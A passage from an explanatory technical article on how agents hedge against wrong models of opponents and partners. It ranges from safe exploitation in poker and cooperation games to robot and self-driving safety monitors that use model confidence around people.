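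A more practical option is to learn the new behaviour. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, did this in a soccer game on a 7-by-7 grid, with an agent that knew a good response to each of six opponent strategies. When its win rate over recent games fell too low, the agent treated the opponent's strategy as unknown, learned a response from scratch, and added both to its library. After the opponent switched to a new strategy in the 200th game, this agent recovered, while agents with fixed libraries did not.

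Tracking the win rate has an advantage over testing the predictions themselves, because it ignores wrong predictions that do no harm. But the agent has to lose games before it notices a problem, and it keeps losing while it learns. Those losses are acceptable in simulated soccer, whereas the merging car loses 20 points for each failed merge. Yang and colleagues also assume that the opponent won't change again while the agent is learning.

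Sometimes the list is adequate, but the partner has switched to another type on it. Mirsky and colleagues note that an agent may then struggle to recover because its belief in the new type has fallen close to zero. Resetting the beliefs to the prior solves this without adding any types. An agent can distinguish a switch from a missing type by testing the listed types against recent actions only.

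Agents that never test for fit have to rely on the nearest type. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* guarantees that an agent with a truly novel partner does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy from training. For the merging car and its 85% driver, that response is to merge, so the car can lose an average of 2.15 per merge and still meet the guarantee.

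Asking is often the easiest response when the partner is a person. A household robot that can't explain why its partner leaves the boxes can ask whether they are too heavy, but a self-driving car in traffic has no time to ask.

Albrecht and colleagues suggest a maximin plan as the fallback, which for the car means waiting. Because the car loses little by waiting, it can use a less strict test. If it rejects "courteous" after two refusals in 20 merges instead of three, false alarms with courteous drivers rise from 0.7% to 6%, an average loss of 0.03 per later merge. But the chance of catching the 85% driver rises from 60% to 82%, an average gain of 0.49. If all other drivers are courteous, the less strict test is better on average when more than about 1 driver in 17 resembles the 85% driver.

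## Limiting how far a plan relies on the inferred type

A test of fit takes time to detect the driver who yields 85% of the time. Until it does, the merging car has to act on a model that may be wrong, but it can allow for that possibility when it plans.

Suppose the car assumes that the other driver follows the "courteous" model except with probability *e*, in which case the driver never yields. Merging then scores

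(1 − *e*) × 0.58 + *e* × (−20) = 0.58 − 20.58*e*.

This falls below 0, the score for waiting, once *e* exceeds 0.028, so waiting is better if the car has more than about 2.8% doubt about its model. Watching 20 merges can hardly reduce its doubt below that. The real driver yields as often as a courteous driver with an *e* of about 13%. In practice the car would nearly always wait, so it would lose as much as it does with the maximin plan.

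### Reversible actions

The car does better if it has a third option, edging forward. This lowers its score by 0.2 for lost time but shows whether the other driver yields while the car still has room to stop. If the driver yields, the car completes the merge and scores 0.8. Otherwise it stops and scores −0.2.

| Driver | Merge | Edge forward | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous (yields 98% of the time) | +0.58 | +0.78 | 0 |
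| Assertive (30%) | −13.70 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Real driver (85%) | −2.15 | +0.65 | 0 |
| Driver who never yields | −20 | −0.20 | 0 |

Edging forward is the best choice with any driver who yields between 20% and 99% of the time, including the courteous, assertive and real drivers. The car therefore needs little information about the driver's type. If it is planning for a courteous driver, edging forward stays better than waiting until its doubt about that model reaches about 80%.

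Edging also helps with mistaken distrust, because the car sees the other driver's response every time, for a fifth of a point.

All this works only if the car can stop and the other driver's response is a reliable sign. If some drivers slow down and then go ahead anyway, edging forward with the real driver is no longer worthwhile once about 1 in 27 apparent yields is false. The Google car that touched a bus in 2016 was moving slowly, but it was already moving into the bus's path. A separate safety monitor can use speeds and distances to check whether there is room to stop, without guessing anyone's type.

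### Restricted Nash responses

Most tasks offer too many plans for a designer to find a good hedge by inspection. Researchers have worked out how to compute one mainly in two-player poker, a zero-sum game, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. In such games a Nash equilibrium strategy is also a maximin plan, which means it wins at least a fixed amount on average, the *value* of the game, against any opponent. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much an ideal opponent could gain from it beyond that value. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, but it wins little from weak players.

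Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, first measured how badly a best response does against the wrong opponent. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each model. They then played every response against every program and against a near-equilibrium strategy. The scores below are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750.

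| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against the seven others | Against PsOpti4 | Average against the seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to that program | 2,170 | −472 | 137 | −167 |
| Restricted Nash response | 582 | 7 | 85 | 37 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 93 | 51 | 36 | 59 |

A60 is a terrible player, yet the best responses to the six other programs all lost to it. Even a small error in the model reduced winnings. Two of the programs differed only in how long their designers had run the same algorithm, but the best response to the first won 30% less against the second than a response made for the second did.

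The restricted Nash response in the table comes from solving a modified game. Before each hand, a random draw decides whether the opponent must follow the model, which happens with probability *p*, or is free to play its best response to the agent's strategy. The agent doesn't see the result, so it needs one strategy that copes with both. Solving the game with *p* = 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and *p* = 1 gives a best response to the model. The merging calculation has the same form, with *p* = 1 − *e*.

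The result is the best possible hedge in a precise sense. Suppose the restricted response has exploitability *ε*. Its score in the modified game is

*p* × (score against the model) + (1 − *p*) × (value of the game − *ε*).

Any other strategy with exploitability of *ε* or less would do at least as well on the second part. If it also did better against the model, its total would be higher. That is impossible because the restricted response is the agent's best strategy in the modified game. So no strategy that is at least as safe wins more from the modelled opponent.

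Johanson and colleagues set *p* separately for each program so that exploitability came to about 100. They found that moving slightly away from a full best response greatly reduces exploitability and gives up little in winnings. They also built two players, one with four restricted responses and one with four best responses, that each chose among their stored responses according to results. Against two competition programs that neither player had a model of, the player with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did, while the one with best responses did poorly.

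### Trusting the model only where there is data

A single value of *p* treats the model as equally reliable everywhere, but some situations in poker come up constantly and others hardly ever. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) showed the effect of this with an overly aggressive program as the opponent. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the restricted response easier to exploit and also less successful against the program. A model built from a million games of the program playing itself was useless, because the program never reached many of the situations that the agent would create, and the model assumed that the opponent would call every bet in them.

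Their *data-biased response* gives each decision point its own *p*, based on the number *n* of times the agent has seen the opponent act there. One version uses

*p* = *p*max × *n* / (*n* + *s*),

where *p*max caps the agent's trust and *s* sets how quickly the trust grows. Where the agent has no data, *p* is zero and it prepares for the worst. This version did not overfit, and neither did two others that required or gradually built up to ten observations. A version that trusted the model fully after one observation did. With gradual trust, even 100 games of data did little harm, though they also brought little gain, and self-play data became usable.

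The merging car could apply this by dropping its type list and modelling a driver by the share of merges at which that driver has yielded. With *s* = 1 and *p*max = 1, the car gives a driver who has yielded *n* times out of *n* a yielding probability of *n*/(*n* + 1), because it assumes that the driver otherwise never yields. This probability passes the threshold of 20/21 after 21 yields in a row. A car that starts with even odds on its two types passes the threshold after three. The real driver has about a 3% chance of yielding 21 times in a row, compared with 65% for a courteous driver. Meanwhile, the car can edge forward if the road allows.

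The formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. Johanson and Bowling proved that it gives the strategy with the best worst-case score over a set of priors, each carrying no more weight than *s* observations. An agent that cannot justify one prior over another can therefore protect itself against choosing a bad one, and this protection fades as the number of real observations grows relative to *s*.

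### Risking only what the agent has won

An agent that plays a restricted response accepts some expected loss, from the first hand onward, if its model of the opponent is wrong. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm had conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent without risking a payoff below the value of the game, but they disproved this themselves in 2015. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that safe exploitation depends on *gifts*, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. The agent plays the equilibrium, tracks how much it has gained from gifts, and departs from the equilibrium only when that total covers the most it could lose by doing so.

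In Rock-Paper-Scissors, no mistake by an opponent counts as a gift, because the equilibrium strategy of choosing each move a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent. A strictly safe agent therefore has to keep playing this strategy, even against an opponent who has played rock a thousand times in a row.

Suppose players may also pass, which loses a point to any of the three moves. If the opponent passes once, the agent's account gains 1 point. The agent can then play paper with certainty against the suspected rock player. If the opponent plays scissors instead, the agent loses that point and returns to random play, no worse off than if it had been cautious throughout. If the opponent plays rock, the account grows and the agent can keep playing paper. The account records what the agent's strategy would win on average against each move the opponent makes, so luck does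 not add to it.

An earlier scheme, *safe policy selection*, gives the agent a small extra allowance each round, which shrinks over time. The agent can therefore start relying on its prediction before it receives a gift, but the scheme's guarantee holds only in the long run. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini (2017) tested the scheme against an opponent that watched for 50 rounds and then played a best response to what it had seen. By then the agent had built up such a large allowance that it was slow to change course. The agent was losing what it had won earlier, and a patient opponent could take much of that back.

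In a large game, nobody has an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programs fall back on approximations, which an ideal opponent could already exploit and which vary in quality. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety against the worst case of the agent's own default strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly argues that adapting to an opponent should not make a strategy more exploitable than it would otherwise be.

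### Checking the strategy before playing it

An agent can also compute the exploitability of its chosen strategy directly, before using it. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, do this in Leduc hold'em, a form of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. Their agent starts with a near-equilibrium strategy and a budget, the highest exploitability it may accept. In the main experiment this is 0.15 chips per hand, where each player stakes one chip to enter. At six points in an 800-hand match, the agent does the following:

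1. It sorts the opponent's past actions into 12 groups of similar situations and puts a confidence interval around how often each action occurs. These intervals form a *confidence sequence*, which stays valid however often the agent checks it. The chance of ever wrongly flagging an action is at most 5% over the whole match, for an opponent whose strategy doesn't change.
2. It flags an action only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
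3. It builds a cautious model from the flagged actions. If the equilibrium strategy folds 20% of the time and the opponent's interval runs from 35% to 65%, the model says 35%. Everywhere else it assumes equilibrium play.
4. It computes a restricted response to this model for some value of *p*, then searches the full game for the opponent strategy that would hurt this response most. If the resulting exploitability is within budget, the agent may play the response and try a higher *p*. If not, it tries a lower one.

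The fourth step is the important one, because it makes no use of the model. A wrong model can produce a response that wins nothing, but the agent will never play a strategy that loses more than 0.15 chips per hand on average relative to the value of the game, even to an opponent who knows exactly what it will do. (The value itself comes from a near-equilibrium computation, so the limit carries a small numerical error.)

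Li and Huang first looked at restricted responses to an exact model of the opponent. Against one opponent that deviated strongly by calling too often, the restricted response with *p* = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain, with 6% of its exploitability. The most exploitable strategy in this comparison was the best response to the opponent that deviated least. When the opponent plays almost perfectly, many of the agent's choices are nearly equal in value, and a best response always picks the slightly better one for a tiny gain.

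They then had the agent learn about 24 opponents from play. Half of these made one or two glaring errors, and the rest deviated slightly almost everywhere. The table gives the average gain per hand over the last fifth of each match:

| Method | Mean gain | Highest exploitability | Opponents it lost to overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 0 | About 0 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | Not checked | 3 |
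| Coin flip between equilibrium and best response | 0.227 | 2.04 | 0 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 | 0 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the agent played the equilibrium strategy, used a tenth of hands to test a suspected weakness, and switched to a full best response once its winnings confirmed the weakness. It did not switch against any of the 12 opponents with slight deviations. Against three opponents, it kept running tests that reduced its winnings and never reached a conclusion.

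The coin flip won slightly more than Li and Huang's method with the same model, but its exploitability was nearly 14 times the permitted level. It plays an extreme strategy in full half the time, so it has half that strategy's exploitability. A restricted response adjusts each decision instead. The merging car faces a similar choice. With the real driver, flipping a coin between merging and waiting loses an average of 1.08, while edging forward gains 0.65.

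The fixed restricted response came close to Li and Huang's method on both measures, so most of the improvement over the all-or-nothing rule seems to come from hedging. The check adds assurance of staying within the budget, which matters when the designer has picked *p* badly. On a smaller set of opponents, a fixed *p* of 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%.

A budget matters even more when an opponent sets a trap. One opponent in Li and Huang's tests first showed their agent a serious weakness, then played a best response to the agent's new strategy. Over the match, the agent lost 0.009 chips per hand with a budget and 1.25 without one.

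An agent limited in this way is slow to exploit its opponents' mistakes. Li and Huang's method earned only about 18% of what a best response to the true strategy would have earned. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time rather than 10% requires around a thousand observations, but 800 hands gave between 40 and 155 of them for each group of situations. Of the 12 opponents with slight deviations, the agent found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, three opponents had blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, but the agent won nothing extra from any of them in 800 hands because the situations in which they blundered came up too rarely.

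The exact check also requires searching the entire game. This takes about three milliseconds in Leduc, which has 288 decision points for the two players, but it is infeasible in full-scale poker and even less feasible in traffic.

Some researchers consider such caution excessive. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that an agent with a fairly good model should prepare for an opponent slightly different from the model, and that assuming a perfect adversary overestimates the opponent. They show that small errors in the model do only limited harm. If the model's probability for each action is off by less than *δ*, the agent's expected score is off by less than *M* × *N* × *δ*, where *M* is the largest possible gain or loss and *N* is the number of actions the opponent can take.

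For the merging car, *M* is 20 and *N* is 2. The car's whole expected gain from merging is 0.58, and to keep the error below that, the formula requires a predicted chance of yielding that is within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. The formula is deliberately cautious, and the true margin is 2.8 points. The real driver's chance of yielding differs from the "courteous" type's by 13 points, which would be a small error in most games. Ganzfried and Sun's argument is good when wrong predictions lose about as much as correct ones gain, as in much of poker, but weak when one failure cancels 20 successes.

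### What changes when the agents cooperate

These guarantees come from zero-sum games, and *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that restricted Nash and *ε*-safe responses are specific to two-player zero-sum games. In two-player poker, the opponent's best strategy for itself is also the worst for the agent, so preparing for a self-interested opponent also prepares the agent for the worst case. In teamwork, a self-interested partner is usually helpful, and the agent will rarely meet the worst possible partner.

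Preparing for the worst possible partner can achieve nothing. Suppose a household robot and a person have to move a table. Lifting it scores 3 if the person holds up their end, and sliding it scores 2 if the person pushes. If the person walks away, both plans score 0. Because the worst case is the same for both, a limit on worst-case loss permits either, and the robot picks whichever its model of the person favours. Damer and Gini note that this problem arises in any game where the other player has a punishing move that makes every plan fail, and they do not use safe policy selection in such games.

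In other games, preparing for the worst rules out cooperation. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) considers young players who meet older ones, some honest and some strategic. A young player who cooperates with a strategic older one gets *ℓ* less than by defecting. A young player who judges each action by its worst case therefore defects whenever *ℓ* is above zero, however likely it is that the older player is honest. The same reasoning leads to defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting guarantees 2 points per round and cooperating only 1.

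Risking only past winnings works better here. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can do this by keeping an account that starts at 1 point. After every round, it adds its score minus the 2 points it could have guaranteed itself. It cooperates if the account holds at least 1 point and betrays otherwise. Mutual cooperation adds a point, and being betrayed while cooperating subtracts one.

This agent scores 199 over 100 rounds with a partner that always betrays, instead of 200. It scores 300 with a trigger agent, while an agent that starts by betraying scores at most 202. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once there is evidence that the other agent is uncooperative, and this agent fits that definition.

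The rule also works when agents make mistakes. Suppose two agents following it each make the wrong move 5% of the time, the error rate that soon ended cooperation between the unforgiving pair. Mutual cooperation adds 2 points to their combined accounts, a one-sided betrayal adds 1, and mutual betrayal leaves them unchanged. The combined total starts at 2 and never falls, so at least one agent always has enough points to cooperate. If the other agent's account is empty, that agent betrays once, gains 2 points and normally goes back to cooperating.

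But the rule guarantees only the 2 points per round that the agent could have earned by betraying from the start. A partner who betrays every second round keeps the account from running out, so the agent goes on cooperating and averages 2 points per round while the partner averages 3.5. The agent would need a stricter rule, such as a limit on how often it forgives, to protect a fair share of the gains from cooperation.

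### Separating selfish partners from hostile ones

Damer and Gini deal with selfish and hostile partners separately. Their agent weighs its prediction against the possibility that the partner will see its strategy and respond in the partner's own interest. It also limits how much it could lose to a partner who only wants to hurt it.

They tested this in the Traveller's Dilemma. Two players each name a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gains an extra 1 and the other loses 1. Matching the other player's number is always a best reply, so any two equal numbers form a Nash equilibrium. Naming one less earns just as much, though, and if the players keep undercutting each other, they end up at 1, which is also the maximin plan. A player who commits to 10 does much better than this with a selfish partner, whose best replies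 are 9 and 10. Either reply earns the partner 10 points and leaves the first player with at least 8.

Over 100 rounds with a partner who always played a best response, Damer and Gini's agent did well, while the restricted Nash response quickly fell to naming 1. With a hostile partner, the loss limit eventually brought their agent down to naming 1 too, an adjustment the same agent never made without the limit. Damer and Gini acknowledge that a mildly hostile partner also drives the agent to its guaranteed minimum, although giving that partner more reason to cooperate might have worked better.

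*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) models a partner that, with probability *ε*, does whatever hurts the agent most, and otherwise plays its own best response. The agent chooses its best strategy against this mixture. Ganzfried proves that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game, including games with more than two players. Finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which is already impractical in many large games.

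In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, both score 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each swerves 90% of the time. A hostile driver always goes straight. If the probability *ε* that the other driver is hostile is below 10%, a selfish driver can compensate by swerving slightly more often, and the agent's equilibrium strategy still works. Above 10%, the chance of a crash is too high and the agent should always swerve.

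In some games, the agent plays a strategy that is neither the equilibrium nor the maximin plan when *ε* is in a middle range. In Ganzfried's example with three targets to defend, that range is about 31% to 57%. The agent has to choose *ε* itself, and Ganzfried suggests higher values for driving and national security, where lives are at stake.

Safe equilibrium suits encounters like Chicken or merging, where the agent has a safe action to retreat to. It doesn't help the robot with the table. If a hostile person makes both plans score 0, then lifting scores 3 × (1 − *ε*) and sliding scores 2 × (1 − *ε*), so lifting wins for every *ε* below 1. Yet the person may be neither hostile nor fully capable. Someone who can always push but loses their grip in 40% of lifts makes lifting worth 1.8 and sliding 2. (Regret, which compares each score with the best achievable with that partner, would count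 this mistake and ignore the person who walks away.)

Ganzfried allows designers who have a model of the other player to use it in place of the hostile part. For the robot, that would be a model of people with a weak grip. If these people have only a one in three chance of dropping the table, the two plans are equally good, so the model needs a roughly accurate failure rate. The designers also need to have thought of including such a model.

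## Staying safe around people whose behaviour the model misses

A poker program can fall back on an equilibrium strategy and still play every hand, but a robot that shares a room with people has no comparable fallback. A person could step into its path at almost any moment, and a robot that prepared for every possible step would hardly move. Designers therefore usually give the robot a general model of how people act, and the safer designs also have it keep checking how well that model fits the person nearby.

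### The noisily rational model

The most common model assumes that people tend to choose what is best for them but don't always manage it. The probability of each action is proportional to

exp(*β* × reward),

where exp(*x*) is *e* to the power *x* and the reward measures how good the action is for the person, including what it leads to. The number *β* (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Researchers call such a person *noisily rational*.

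For example, a person walking to a door can go straight there or take a curved route that is 1 metre longer. If the reward is minus the distance walked, the straight route's reward is higher by 1, and the person chooses it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*)).

| *β* | Straight route | Longer route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

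A robot that uses a *β* of 10 will cross the longer route because it predicts that nobody will be there. With a *β* of 0.05, it has to keep clear of both routes. In practice, the robot applies the formula again at every step of its prediction, so with a low *β* the places where the person might be will soon cover much of the room.

### Reading beta as confidence

*β* originally described the person. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) instead call it *model confidence*, and their robot estimates it continuously from how well its model predicts the person. A low *β* may mean only that the model lacks something. For example, someone who walks around spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, but looks irrational to a robot whose model doesn't include the spill.

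The robot holds beliefs over about ten values of *β*, updates them by Bayes' rule after each movement, and averages the predictions. For a simpler example with two values, suppose the robot starts with even odds on 10 and 0.05, then sees the person choose the direct option ten times in a row. The odds are now about 800 to 1 in favour of 10, and the robot puts the chance of a detour on the next movement at 0.07%. If the person then takes a detour, the odds drop to about 1 to 13 and the predicted chance of another detour rises to 45%, so the robot becomes cautious even though it has no model of why the person turned.

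A long run of good predictions could slow this down. After 50 direct choices, it would take four detours in a row to reverse the odds. Fisac and colleagues prevent this delay by letting the beliefs drift back towards equal probabilities between observations. If each drift covers 1% of the distance, the low value always has at least a 0.5% probability before the next observation, and a single detour is enough to reverse the odds.

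A test of fit either rejects a model or keeps it, but confidence in a model can fall gradually and recover when the person becomes predictable again.

To try the method out, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. They compared it with drones that kept *β* fixed at 0.05 or 10:

- When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about, all three drones did about equally well.
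- When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while both of the others came closer. It also reached its own goal sooner.
- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

The adaptive drone therefore didn't buy its safety with time, at least in these walks. But the recorded people could not react to the drone, which flew at only 0.25 metres per second. (Fisac and colleagues also flew a real one around a person as a demonstration.)

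The drone's 1% limit on each path's collision risk is also less strict than it looks, because the planner saves time by counting only the riskiest moment of the path. A path with a 0.9% risk at each of five moments would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 4.5%. Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to catch such cases before they become dangerous.

### A monitor that overrides the planner

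Another approach keeps the planner unchanged and adds a *safety monitor*, which takes control only when a collision is close to becoming unavoidable. Many monitors find that point using *reachability analysis*, which works backwards from a collision to find every situation in which the robot could no longer guarantee avoiding it against all possible actions by the person.

Suppose a robot car is following a human driver, both travelling at 20 metres per second. The robot can brake at 6 m/s² and needs 33.3 metres to stop, while the driver can brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 25 metres. If both brake fully at the same moment, they will collide if the gap is under 8.3 metres, so the monitor has to act before the gap gets that small. If the monitor ruled out braking harder than 7 m/s², the critical gap would shrink to 4.8 metres. The robot could then drive closer, but at any gap under 8.3 metres it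 would still hit a driver who braked at 8 m/s².

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, narrow the driver's possible actions in this way, but only while their model fits. Their monitor works as follows:

1. It considers two roles for the driver. A *leader* picks a path and expects the robot to adapt, and a *follower* adapts to the robot. Each role comes with a *β* of 0.1, 1 or 20, and the monitor updates its beliefs over the six combinations from the last two seconds of driving.
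2. It averages the predictions of all six and discards manoeuvres with a probability of 0.1% or less.
3. It takes the most extreme acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining manoeuvres as the driver's limits.
4. It finds the situations in which a driver who stayed within those limits could force a collision in the next two seconds. (This calculation is slow, so the monitor looks up the answer in a set computed beforehand.)
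5. The planner stays in control until the car reaches the edge of that set. The monitor then steers or brakes away from danger.

If the driver fits neither role, belief shifts to the lowest *β*. Hardly any manoeuvre is then unlikely enough to rule out, so the monitor goes back to guarding against everything the other car can physically do.

Tian and colleagues tested this in simulations of a roundabout and a highway lane change, with 20 interactions per condition. One kind of driver followed the model closely, one followed it with more noise, and a distracted one held the controls steady and ignored the robot. The robot's planner always assumed that the driver was a follower, so the monitor had real mistakes to catch. The table gives the average number of time steps per interaction in which the monitor overrode the planner:

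| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case monitor | Roundabout, Tian and colleagues' monitor | Highway, worst-case monitor | Highway, Tian and colleagues' monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Fits with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

There were no collisions in any of these conditions. At the roundabout, the new monitor intervened 80% less with drivers who fit the model, and the robot's score rose by 28%. With the distracted driver, it intervened almost as often as the old monitor, which was appropriate because that driver did not fit the model.

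They then removed model confidence, so the monitor inferred the driver's role but always relied fully on its model. With the distracted driver at the roundabout, it overrode the planner in only 11.3 steps on average, and 25% of the interactions ended in a collision, compared with none when model confidence was included.

These samples are small. If 25% means five collisions in 20 interactions and the two versions were equally safe, all five collisions would happen with the same version about 5% of the time. A monitor with a true collision rate of 14% would also get through 20 interactions without a collision about 5% of the time. The drivers were simulated too, and Tian and colleagues used the model to build the ones who fit it.

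Tian and colleagues replayed recordings of 200 interactions between real drivers, with one car in the role of the robot. Their monitor flagged fewer interactions as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, which gives their approach some support, but it still flagged some of what the human drivers had done. Even when the limits on the other driver's behaviour were taken from that driver's actual movements over the next two seconds, the monitor was more cautious than real drivers are.

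### Robots that freeze

A robot may stop altogether if its predictions of where people might go cover every path it could take. Researchers call this the *frozen robot* problem. It makes a delivery robot useless if, for example, the robot never gets through a doorway.

Confidence in a model can be low because the model ignores how people respond to the robot. Tian and colleagues also tested a monitor that still used model confidence but assumed the driver would act as if the robot weren't there. With drivers who were ready to cooperate, it overrode the planner in 24.7 steps on average, slightly more than the worst-case monitor did. The model included no reason for a driver to slow down and let the robot in, so when drivers did this, confidence stayed low and the robot treated their courtesy as a warning sign, even though the confidence measure was working as intended.

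*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) applies Fisac and colleagues' approach to a wheeled robot among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. Earlier versions handled at most two people and moved slowly, because they computed a probability for every place a person could be. The new method instead simulates 8,192 possible walks at once on a graphics processor, and can update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second. Speed matters because a person and a robot moving towards each other can close a quarter of a metre in a tenth of a second.

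Even with faster prediction, the robot was still too cautious. It hesitated because the predictions filled most of the free floor. To fix this, Lu and colleagues assumed that a person who is standing still will not suddenly move fast. That frees a lot of space but gives less protection against somebody who does. The robot still had near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people moving differently from the model. They also noticed that people often changed course because of the robot, which their model doesn't cover.

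*Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance in motor racing, avoids modelling people's intentions. Its safety filter changes the driver's commands as little as it can while keeping the car safe. This suits a car whose controls are shared by the driver and the software, but a robot cannot adjust a pedestrian's steps.

### Surprises that come too late

The obvious objection to model confidence is that it falls only after the person has surprised the robot. In the walking example, the robot gave the detour a probability of 0.07% just before it happened, far below the 1% limit on collisions, so a planner would have accepted a path straight across the detour. Safety then depends on how much room the robot has left once the surprise has begun.

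Lowering confidence in a model when its predictions fail can sometimes give a self-driving car enough time to avoid a crash. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies this idea to a neural network that predicts how cars will move. At the lowest confidence, the method widens the range of predicted steering and acceleration almost sixfold. In one recorded scene, a stationary car begins a U-turn from the far lane while a simulated self-driving car approaches at 21 metres per second. The network predicted that the other car would stay put or creep forward. The other car's first movements lowered the confidence, and the self-driving car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked smoothly. Without model confidence, it detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed, because it needed 22 metres to stop even at full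 braking.

The two seconds gained were decisive here because the surprising movement began well before it became dangerous. Someone who steps off the kerb right in front of a car gives no such warning. Nakamura and Bansal tested only two scenes, chosen because the predictor was likely to fail in them, and tuned the lowest confidence level by hand until both ended safely. Their results show that the method can work in time, but provide little evidence of how often it would.

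*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) uses a safety filter that plans for the delay in identifying a person's type. The filter guards against every action available to any type that is still reasonably probable, and it predicts how its probability estimates will change as it observes more. If half a second of observation will show whether a person is walking or riding a Segway, the car may continue as long as it could still stop half a second from now.

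In Hu's simulation, a car meets a person who may be on foot, at up to 2 metres per second, or on a Segway, at up to 8. The person's movements come from a program trained to cause accidents, and it learned to keep the car unsure which it was facing. The car still stayed safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials and finished its drive in nearly all of them. A filter that ignored what the car could learn kept it safe in only 77.7% and let it finish in 37.6%. (Both filters are neural networks that approximate the exact calculation, so the second lacks the guarantee that worst-case planning has in theory.)

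Late or wrong inference was nevertheless behind most of the accidents. Hu ran 20,000 further trials with a slightly stricter filter:

| The person's actions | Trials | Unsafe outcomes | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always within the limits the car inferred | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Outside those limits at some point | 475 | 338 | 71% |

The objection is therefore right about the source of the danger, though in this simulation such failures occurred in only about 2.4% of trials. Hu predicts them with a second network, which estimates from the starting situation whether the car's inference is likely to fail. If it is, the car hands control to a human driver or a more conservative filter before anything surprising has happened. The network rejected just under 5% of starting situations. Among the rest, unsafe outcomes fell from 438 to 107 in 20,000 trials, and inference had failed in 101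 of those 107.

The resulting guarantee of at least 99.21% safe trials, up from 97.34%, holds only for people who behave like the simulated opponent. A cyclist moving at 10 metres per second would be outside the filter's limits for both of its types.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) also describes a robot that takes precautions before anyone surprises it. The robot adds a safety margin based on how wrong its predictions were in recorded encounters, and it learns which circumstances call for a larger one. It can then be careful in a confusing crowd even if everyone has been predictable so far. In simulations with pedestrian models trained on real data, this reduced collisions while the robot still usually reached its goal. However, the safety guarantee covers each time step separately, so the risk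 can add up over a long encounter.

Even with these measures, a fast robot is still unsafe at close range around someone it has misjudged. Model confidence works best when the robot always keeps enough room to stop, as the merging car does when it edges forward.

### Corrections the robot cannot explain

A robot can use the noisily rational model to predict people's actions from their rewards, or in reverse, to infer what they want by watching what they do. Researchers call the second use *reward inference*. If the list of possible goals lacks the real one, the robot learns the wrong goal and pursues it even when nobody is nearby.

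In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied a robot arm that carries a cup to a table while a person pushes it to correct its movement. Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table, but the person wants the cup upright. When the person turns the cup, the arm also moves up or down a little. With an ordinary learning method, the robot treats this as a preference about height and changes its path. The person then has to correct the height too, and the arm starts to waver between heights.

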